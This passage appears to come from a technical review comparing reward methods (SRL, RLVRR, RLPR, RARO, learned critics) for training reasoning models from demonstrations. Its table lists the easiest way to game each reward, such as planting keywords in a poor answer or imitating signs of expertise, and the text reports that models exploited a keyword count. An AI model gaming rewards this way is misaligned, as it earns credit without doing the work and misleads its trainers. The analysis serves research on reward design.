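A learned critic also remains useful after training. When RARO's critic picked the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3 to 53.6 percent. Unlike a verifier that checks only the final answer, a learned critic can locate errors within a solution. Fanconi and colleagues used theirs to find planted errors by looking for the point where the reward dropped most. Their best critic identified the correct 15-token stretch 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent by chance.

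### Better answers, gaming and style

If a model finds a better answer than the demonstration, most of these rewards count the difference against it:

| Method | Can a better answer earn full reward? | Easiest way to game it | What transfers besides content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | no, only an identical step | copy the likely wording and get a detail wrong | wording of the steps |
| RLSR | only if its embedding matches | stay on topic and be wrong | whatever the encoder detects |
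| RLVRR | yes, if it has the same keywords and format | place the keywords in a poor answer | length and formatting |
| RLPR | better reasoning can, a better final answer can't | reason well and write the wrong answer | nothing |
| Fanconi and colleagues' critic | possibly | exploit the critic's mistakes | little, by design |
| RARO | only if the critic takes it for the expert's | imitate signs of expertise | potentially any visible feature |

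For mathematics, the ceiling in the second column matters little for final answers but a lot for methods. SRL would discourage a shorter proof because its steps differ from the expert's, while RLPR would reward any reasoning that makes the same answer likely. RARO's critic is given only the finished answer, so the policy can reason differently from the expert. But the critic is trained to identify the expert's work, not to choose the better work. If the policy's poems became recognizably better than the human ones, a perfect critic would give them no reward.

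In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. The learned critics fit this pattern. When Fanconi and colleagues gave a reward at every token, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4 percent on GSM8K, and in some runs on other data the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. But a reward based on independent evidence can still be exploited if it measures the wrong thing. RLVRR's references don't change during training, yet the model still exploited the simple keyword count.

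A verifier can remove the worst of these loopholes, but only if it checks the same responses. Running RLVR after SRL makes correctness the final training objective, though it may also weaken the style learned during SRL. Adding RLPR's advantages to the verifier's uses both signals at once, but a wrong answer can still receive some reward for good reasoning. Multiplying the two signals, as VARL does, would prevent that, and it would work just as well with an embedding or a set of style checks in place of the discriminator.

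For style, the choice of method depends on whether someone can describe what the demonstrations do well. If so, RLVRR's checks take little compute and are easy to inspect, and they would suit a requirement such as keeping a patch short. RARO, like VARL, can pick up qualities that nobody has written down, but it may also teach the model irrelevant habits of the people who wrote the demonstrations.
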